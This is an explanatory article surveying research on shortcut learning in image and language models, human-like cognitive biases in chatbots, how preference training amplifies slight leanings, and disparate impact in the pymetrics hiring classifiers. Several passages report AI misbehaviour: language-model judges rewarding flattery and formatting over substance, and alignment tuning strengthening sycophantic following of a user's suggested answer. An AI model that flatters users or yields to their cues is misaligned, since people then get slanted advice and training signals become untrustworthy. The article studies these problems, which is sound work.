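| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, on them. After one pass through the data, it was right on 93.8% of new images on average but only 6.7% in the group where it did worst. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on new images, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%. It had fitted the few exceptions in the training set without learning enough about birds to classify new exceptions reliably.

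The average barely reflects this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set. These errors also amplify bias. There are only two labels, so a network that misclassifies a waterbird on land calls it a landbird, which makes the link between background and label stronger in its predictions than in the true labels.

Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in two other tasks. A network that identified blond hair in celebrity photographs, few of which showed blond men, was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate in its worst group. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate in its worst group. Its easy cue was a word such as "no" or "never", which appeared in many of the contradictions.

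The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the best image models are almost as accurate on the worst group in Waterbirds as they are on average. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 98.0% average and 94.9% worst-group accuracy for a version of the image model DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 90.9% and 78.7% for a version with 21 million. Both were given only the centre of each photograph, which made the task easier because the birds are usually there. Other models still do badly. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, reached 75.3% accuracy on average and 47.2% in the worst group.

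### Deleting the group label

Deleting the gender field from a model's data often fails to stop it from treating women and men differently, because other features are proxies for gender. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but also relied on a proxy. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's base rate of pneumonia to make fairly good predictions. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

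The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply to a firm, and its managers interview 300 of the women and 600 of the men. On their applications, 800 of the women and 100 of the men list a career break, which the managers ignore. A developer then removes gender from the data and trains a model on the managers' decisions.

Of the 900 applicants with a break, 300 got an interview (33%), compared with 600 of the 1,100 without one (55%). To the model, a career break therefore predicts rejection, although it had no influence on any decision. The results depend on how the firm uses the model's scores:

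| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed by the managers | 30% | 60% |
| Average score, gender deleted | 38% | 52% |
| Selected with a cut-off at 50%, gender deleted | 20% | 90% |
| Selected with a cut-off at 50%, gender kept | 0% | 100% |

Deleting gender stops the model from rejecting every woman and halves the gap in average scores. But once the firm applies a cut-off, the gap in selection rates grows from 30 percentage points in the managers' decisions to 70, and the impact ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.22.

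A single proxy can carry much of the deleted information. Sagawa and colleagues had a training method that reduced errors on blond men but required each person's gender. When they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% without the method. Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical because many are also useful. For example, an examiner has to score the same wording that can identify a language learner.

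### Surface cues in language models

Text also contains easy cues. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists negation words, the usual position of the answer, and the number of words that two sentences share. A model that uses shared words to decide whether one sentence follows from another will often be right, but it will wrongly conclude that "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man", because the two sentences share every word. Legal texts contain cues that are harder to spot. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined 5,000 three-word phrases used to predict the outcomes of British employment tribunals, and flagged 200 that tended to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to".

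Models can also use familiar phrasing as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each subject, such as countries or authors, had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. When the researchers tested the same facts in a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the largest. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 0.90 to 0.93.

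In one of the paper's examples, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Such nonsense usually didn't produce the expected answer, though. Accuracy was only 0.13 to 0.24 when random words filled the usual pattern.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. When asked to identify the sentiment of a text, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with reworded versions of its "familiar" patterns and 0.36 with the others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4o had trained on. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of the drop may reflect harder questions.

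Surface cues matter especially when a language model judges other models' answers, because developers use these judgments to rank and train models. When *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* varied features such as length, jargon and flattery, models disagreed with the human majority about which answer was better in 39.4% of cases. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

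When only one of two training answers had a structured format, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, whereas models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time in the experiment. This gap may overstate amplification, because people in the experiment also liked lists, and the models that provide training scores disagreed with them in only about 15% of these cases. Jargon is a clearer case of over-reliance. Raters chose it in just 54.4% of comparable training pairs, yet the same scoring models disagreed with people more than half the time.

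Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found that format strongly affected verdicts. Five models judged pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds features such as headings, bullet points and bold type. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time. Two people are a small baseline, but the direction is the same as in the larger experiment. Length had no consistent effect, as Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

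A model can also have the right information and still answer badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Four commercial models each identified at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages, although two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written those messages. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of six open models separated human from AI texts well, but the models themselves answered poorly and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Reluctance to answer "AI" would alone have lowered the ratings of all texts equally, so the models must have weighted the evidence wrongly.

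### Larger and newer models

Larger models resist some misleading cues better. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) altered irrelevant features of the documents that Qwen2.5 models read before answering. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger ones generally gave more consistent answers, but even the largest remained sensitive to the changes. Size didn't help in Shaib's experiment. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that read both images and text, and found that even the strongest often relied on misleading cues.

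Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide the best comparison over time in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They gave the same pairs of answers to two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They added one cue at a time and compared each verdict with the same model's verdict without the cue. They also sent each original question twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed by chance.

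Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the 2024 judges' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts. Soumik also found that position had almost no effect. The newer judges also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded, but they were no less sensitive to an emotional tone or an added citation. Some of this sensitivity may be justified, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear.

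### In defence of simple rules

In some datasets, a simple feature is the best and least biased predictor. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) acknowledges this, although it proposes a way to suppress simple features. Ignoring weaker features can also prevent a network from learning chance details of its training data, as *Gradient Starvation* points out. Training models to resist misleading cues can lower their overall performance, as it did in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

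In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of when learning favors a simple rule. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number of training examples times the extra bits each example needs because of the rule's poor predictions.

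Suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.5 extra bits per image, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per image. The background rule has the shorter total below 2,500 images, and the shape rule has the shorter total above that. For example, the background and shape rules total 600 and 1,200 bits with 1,000 images, and 5,100 and 2,100 bits with 10,000.

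Adding even more data can make things worse, because a network may then have enough examples to learn a complicated cue that predicts the training labels even better but doesn't hold elsewhere. A preference for simple rules protects the network in this case. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with an easy colour cue and hard-to-memorise watermarks, and networks switched between cues much as the theory predicted.

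Simple judgements also cost less. Besides ordinary language models, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The decision models were about as accurate as the 2026 judges on the original questions, cost a thirty-seventh as much, and took a sixth of the time, but they were easier to sway. When a prompt included a claim that most people preferred one answer, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while two decision models built from it changed 26% and 27%. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

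### When reliance becomes over-reliance

A useful cue becomes harmful when its link to the label changes. The background rule is right for 95% of the training images in Waterbirds, but it would be right for only half if both kinds of bird appeared equally often on land and water. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy for models that judge answers about images. In the original data, always picking the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

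The same reaction to a cue can look like good judgement in one test and bias in another. The typed decision models tended to reject answers with citations. When Lukassen and colleagues added a fake citation to the worse answer, a typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they added it to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. More training can also strengthen a model's reliance on a cue that holds only in some settings. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, the model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages now tended to be the reverse of the correct ones.

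Relying on an easy cue can also be harmful when the cue's link to the outcome stays the same, if the errors fall on one group. Suppose a lender's rule is wrong for 50 of 1,000 applicants. If all 50 belong to a minority of 100 people, the rule is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for the minority. This can happen without an obvious shortcut, as in the balanced data that Subramonian and colleagues studied. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a preference for simple patterns can widen the accuracy gap when one group's cases are harder for the model to learn. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each group.

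## Anchoring, framing and other human-like errors in language models

Some cues mislead both language models and people. When Lukassen and colleagues added a claim that most people preferred one answer, some judge models changed their verdicts, much as people often follow a majority. Psychologists have documented many such cognitive biases, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and framing, where a different description of the same facts changes people's choices. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are likely to make similar errors. Researchers have asked whether models make these errors more often than people do, and which part of training causes them.

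### Paired prompts

The usual test compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had models act as a marketing manager setting a budget to promote a new telephone service. In the control prompt, the model chooses what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other prompt is identical, except that the model must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 87%. That number has no basis in the scenario, so if the model allocates more than it did in the control, it is anchoring.

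Malberg and colleagues convert each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1. In its most common form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 40% and 60% give 20/60 = 0.33. A positive score means that the model shifted in the direction psychologists expect from people. The score uses the model's own answer to the control prompt as the baseline, so it can show that a bias exists, but finding out whether people would shift more or less requires giving them the same two prompts.

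Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of choice problems in 1979 that provides a human baseline for framing effects. In one version, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the other, you have received $2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. The final amounts are the same in both versions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

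Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models both versions and told them to treat the two as completely separate. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the certain amount in both versions in all 100 runs.

### Moral and medical advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on two biases, favouring inaction and favouring the answer "no". A model that answers "no" when asked whether a doctor should report a colleague could be showing either bias. Asking whether the doctor should stay silent separates them, because a model that favours inaction would then tend to answer "yes".

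Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to report something and 60% of the time when asked whether to leave it unreported. It then recommends reporting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The 40-point difference comes from its preference for "no". Averaged over both wordings, the model recommends reporting 40% of the time. If people do so 55% of the time, the model favours inaction more than they do.

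*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Cheung and colleagues, who first gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans from a representative sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. In nine further problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did.

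The models' biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" reappeared when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants, whose answers stayed fairly stable. Both biases also appeared in everyday conflicts taken from a Reddit forum, where people showed neither. People do often favour inaction in moral dilemmas, so the models' bias towards inaction amplified a human error. The preference for "no" is different, because people hardly showed it.

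Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases in medical reasoning. They wrote two versions of a short clinical case for each bias and had the models answer as 500 invented clinicians with different specialties, locations and years of experience. GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival rates, but in 12% when the case gave the equivalent death rates. The shift was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians.

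The order of the facts also mattered. If a case began with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed a clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis. If it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease, GPT-4 listed a clot only 26% of the time. Hindsight had a similarly large effect. GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well.

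The comparison with physicians is less direct than Cheung's, because the 34-point figure comes from earlier studies with a similar case. The 500 simulated clinicians are all the same model, so they provide less evidence than 500 doctors would. Their invented backgrounds made no significant difference to how biased the answers were.

GPT-4 did better than doctors at using base rates. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of being ill if 1% of patients have the disease, and a 69% chance if 20% have it. Clinicians often neglect how common the disease is, but GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly 94% of the time for a common disease and 93% for a rare one.

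Gemini showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and some of its biases were the opposite of people's. For example, it was less likely to order a test when the case included pressure to order it. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a model will make the same errors as doctors.

### Economic choices

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen classic questions, a hundred times each. Six questions concern preferences, such as how someone weighs gains against losses or money now against money later. The other ten concern beliefs, such as how likely an event is. The researchers classified each answer as rational, the typical human error, or neither. The table shows the number of questions on which a clear majority of a model's answers fell into the stated class.

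| Model | Preference questions with the typical human error (of 6) | Belief questions with rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama always avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. They also never judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, as many people do. Their answers to other belief questions differed. GPT-4 and Gemini never anchored on an irrelevant number, while Claude did so in 57% of its answers and Llama in all of them.

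Advanced models also gave rational answers to belief questions 41 percentage points more often than older models of the same family, but they gave rational answers to preference questions 23 points less often. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way. Bini and colleagues suspect that more data and computing power help models answer probability questions correctly, while training on human ratings makes their preferences more like people's, but they didn't test either explanation.

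Forecasts gave a more detailed picture of the models' beliefs. The models saw a chart of a random series and predicted its next values. Persistence is the share of today's deviation from the average that is expected to remain tomorrow. If it is 0.2 and today's value is 50 above the average, the best forecast is 10 above it. Someone who believes persistence is 0.6 will forecast 30 above it. People typically overestimate persistence, and so did the smaller models. The larger ones estimated it almost correctly when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving them the exact formula behind the series made their short-term forecasts more biased, although the same information had not changed people's forecasts.

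Extra information also did little good when Bini and colleagues tried to correct the biases:

- One sentence telling the model to think as a rational investor who maximises expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points for preference questions and 3.3 points for belief questions. The second figure is only weakly significant.
- Telling the model to think as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points for preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.
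- Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor sentence brought no improvement on the three questions about gains, losses and probabilities.
- Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings instead, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers to those three questions by about 29 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute the last result to information overload. Another possible explanation is that describing human errors in detail makes a model more likely to produce them, even when it is told to avoid them. Anyone who adds a long warning to a prompt needs to check that it helps. All twelve models are now old, so these results may not apply to current ones.

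### Surveys of many biases

Larger surveys cover more biases and models, but they don't compare the models with people on the same questions. BiasBuster, a test set that Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2024, was used both to measure biases and to correct them automatically. Malberg and colleagues point out that it covers only five biases and one setting, student admissions. They extended the approach to 30 biases and 200 management scenarios, with 30,000 test cases, and ran it on 20 models.

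Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased. The smallest model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, had unusually low scores on many biases, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Its low scores probably reflect erratic answers more than good judgement.

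Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.41 for anchoring here, although it never anchored on the classic question that Bini and colleagues used. A classic question may have a factual answer that a model can recall, but an imaginary marketing manager's budget has no correct answer. Passing a well-known test for a bias is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist that bias in workplace decisions.

On average, the models strongly reversed two human biases. People tend to stick with the status quo, and to sell investments that have risen while keeping those that have fallen. In both tests, the models preferred change, whereas the models in Cheung's study favoured inaction. The difference may arise because Malberg's scenarios concern business decisions and Cheung's concern moral ones. If so, a model's score in one field is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

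In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, with 45 models and 2.8 million responses. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, and varied how much detail each prompt contained. On average, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses matched the biased option. Larger models tended to give fewer biased responses. More detail reduced availability bias (judging an event by how easily examples come to mind) by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances) by up to 8.8%.

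These percentages depend on what the researchers count as biased. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a dress shirt, and have to say which is the therapist. The researchers treat choosing the person in the shirt as a bias, but if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, that choice is the better guess. In another example, they treat taking 100 coins for certain as a bias because the alternative gamble pays 150 on average. But economists generally accept some dislike of risk as rational, and Bini and colleagues count the certain amount as the rational answer in both of Kahneman and Tversky's versions.

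Paired prompts avoid part of this problem, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the wording may still carry information. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that a physician may describe a treatment in positive terms because the alternatives are worse, so a patient who responds to the description is using what the physician knows. They also argue that removing a bias requires deciding what should replace it. If a self-driving car favours inaction and stays on course towards three pedestrians, changing that rule means choosing who to put at risk instead. These points are a good reason not to treat a low bias score as proof of good advice, but they are a weaker defence of GPT-4's shift in the lung cancer case, where both versions contained the same clinical facts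 and nothing suggested that the wording reflected a doctor's judgement.

### Text, instruction tuning or preference training

A chatbot could acquire a cognitive bias at any of several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. Preference training then adjusts it towards answers that raters prefer.

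Human-like biases could come from pretraining, because people's habits of judgement affect which words they use together. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict words will reproduce these patterns. However, models often show little bias before tuning. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot strongly favoured inaction and "no". Centaur was also trained further, which suggests that these biases come from what the chatbot learned in its training rather than from further training itself. The comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, because Llama's chatbot training includes both.

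According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors in early GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, but Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning could introduce biases that the pretrained model lacked.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much a language model's biases depend on the pretrained model. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each of two instruction datasets, one mostly single tasks and the other mostly conversations. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in the twelve resulting models and checked whether the models with the most similar results shared a pretrained model or a dataset.

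Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly items fall into groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. The difference is statistically significant, but a score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. The random seed also affected individual biases, some of which were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, so a single tuned model is weak evidence about the effect of its training data.

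Tuning can still change a model's biases considerably. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on a test of whether they judged valid arguments by how believable the conclusion was. After tuning on their original datasets, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies, which tuning then brings out. Both results fit that explanation, but OLMo and T5 also differ in design, which may account for some of what the researchers attribute to pretraining. Their controlled experiment also left out preference training.

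*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined the internal states of models given seven cues that can change their answers, such as a user suggesting a different answer. Pretrained models almost never followed the cues, but their internal states contained a faint trace of the bias. Alignment tuning made this trace three to five times as strong and turned it into a pattern that influenced the answers. Before tuning, only the user's suggestion, the one cue that resembles an instruction, had left a clear trace.

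This evidence is harder to interpret because a pretrained model isn't trained to respond to a user, so its resistance to a user's suggestion may not reflect good judgement. Pretraining and tuning also aren't fully separate, because the developers of Qwen2.5 used already tuned models to filter its pretraining data, and models from the same line wrote some of that data.

### How preference training sharpens a lean

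The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight bias can become a strong one. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

Suppose that only two answers are possible. The original model gives answer A with probability p, and the tuned model gives it with probability q. The rewards are r(A) and r(B), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal tuned model has the q that maximises

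q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B) − β · [q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

r(A) − r(B) = β · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

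Training therefore multiplies the original odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap and the penalty. With more than two answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

For example, a model recommends inaction in 60% of its answers to some dilemma and action in 40%. The reward for inaction is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The original odds are 1.5, and exp(0.2/0.1) is 7.39, so the new odds are 11.1. The tuned model recommends inaction about 92% of the time. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

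| β | Share of answers recommending inaction after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

As the penalty approaches zero, the model gives the higher-reward answer every time, much as a cut-off turns a 51% probability into a yes. But preference training doesn't strengthen every existing tendency. If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60/40. If action earns 0.2 more and β is 0.1, the share recommending inaction falls from 60% to 17%.

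A reward gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but it can also come from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces how this would happen under the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers commonly use to turn comparisons into rewards. If raters prefer A to B with probability s, the reward gap is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is zero when raters are evenly divided and 0.12 when 53% prefer A.

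If the original model gives each answer half the time, a gap of 0.12 and a β of 0.1 raise A's share to 77%, although the raters prefer A only 53% of the time. With a β of 1, the tuned model would also give A 53% of the time. Any smaller β amplifies the raters' preference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters who work under stress, for example from reading distressing material. If a fifth of the comparisons come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer immediate emotional reassurance, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more comparisons reduces random errors but not this shift, because it always goes in the same direction. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar errors. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They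 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, so treating all 1,000 as independent would make the average preference look more certain than it is.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data showing that stress changed any model's training. It cites stronger evidence for another rater bias from Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The formula also describes an ideal result. A real reward model fits many pairs imperfectly, and training may stop before reaching the optimum. The derivation shows that preference training can amplify a slight preference, but not how much this contributed to the bias in any particular chatbot.

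### Human-like errors or artefacts of the prompt

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure anything like human judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold, because the way the options were presented distorted the results.

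This objection is strongest against tests with fixed options and a single wording, but it can't explain every result. In Bini's version of the gamble, the certain amount was option B both times. A model with a fixed preference for one letter would have chosen it both times, whereas people typically choose B and then A. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, so a preference for the first or last option should roughly cancel out. Wang and Redelmeier let GPT-4 answer in its own words, which rules out option labels as the cause of its framing effect. However, the models may have learned the answers to Kahneman and Tversky's gamble from the many texts that discuss it.

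The "no" bias is more open to question, because in an ordinary yes-or-no question the verdict, the word and its place in the list of options all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes-or-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. By contrast, reversing the question made almost no overall difference in several of the newest models, but this hid a bias of up to 0.42 toward a particular verdict. Asking for written reasoning changed these effects but did not remove them.

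Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then classified. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions both had scored. The results also closely matched the graded ratings models gave in a separate test (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore had fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format had partly obscured.

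These errors don't require a human-like mind. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* describes the models as lacking true cognition but showing traits that work like human tendencies. Gemini's reversed biases are another reason not to assume that the same mechanism operates in models and people. The mechanism matters to a developer who wants to correct the error, though not to a patient who gets different advice because a prompt gave death rates. Averaging a model's answers over opposite wordings and different option orders can cancel out a preference for a word or position, but not a preference for inaction, which shifts the answers in the same direction in every version.

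## Bias in automated decisions about people

Most of the errors described so far appeared in tests that researchers designed. Evidence from systems in everyday use is harder to get, because the companies that build them rarely share their records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed an exception, the records of pymetrics, a firm that screens job applicants for other companies. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

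Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics collects the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trains a classifier to distinguish those employees from random profiles in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, who make up 58% of applicants for the average position. Recruiters are unlikely to consider the rest, since the average position attracts 2,404 applications.

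### The four-fifths rule, position by position

American regulators look for two things when they apply the four-fifths rule: an impact ratio below 0.8, and a difference in selection rates that is too large to put down to chance. Bommasani and colleagues checked for chance with a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p · (1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group being compared with it, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. For example, if a classifier recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.1, so the position shows adverse impact. With 40 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.75 but z is 1.3, so the position does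 not show adverse impact under this test.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in its own published analysis, every racial group passed. When they tested each position separately, some positions failed:

| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
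| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The last column covers only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 positions for the figure on Black applicants. It also includes a correction for the large number of tests, since some positions would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%.

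A vendor can pass overall and still fail at some positions. Suppose that ten positions each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. At nine of them, the classifier recommends 60 people from each group. At the tenth, it recommends 60 white and 30 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50. Overall, it recommends 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 570 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95.

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the failing positions, and 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. If the classifiers for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed. The number is higher for Asian applicants, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

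American guidelines define adverse impact for each job, so the separate tests are closer to the rule's purpose than the pooled one. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its official example of the calculation appears to merge data from several employers, which could hide failures like these. A failed test can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

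The pymetrics records don't show whether people with high scores did their jobs better, so a disparity could reflect a real difference in suitability, a useless test, or something in between. The training method gives some reason to doubt the test, because a classifier trained to recognise people who play like current employees may not have learned to recognise good employees.

The records also can't show bias amplification. That would require comparing the classifiers' recommendations with their training examples, and Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. The disparities arose even though the games contain no questions about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. The classifiers' only input was how people played, so differences in play must have acted as proxies for race.

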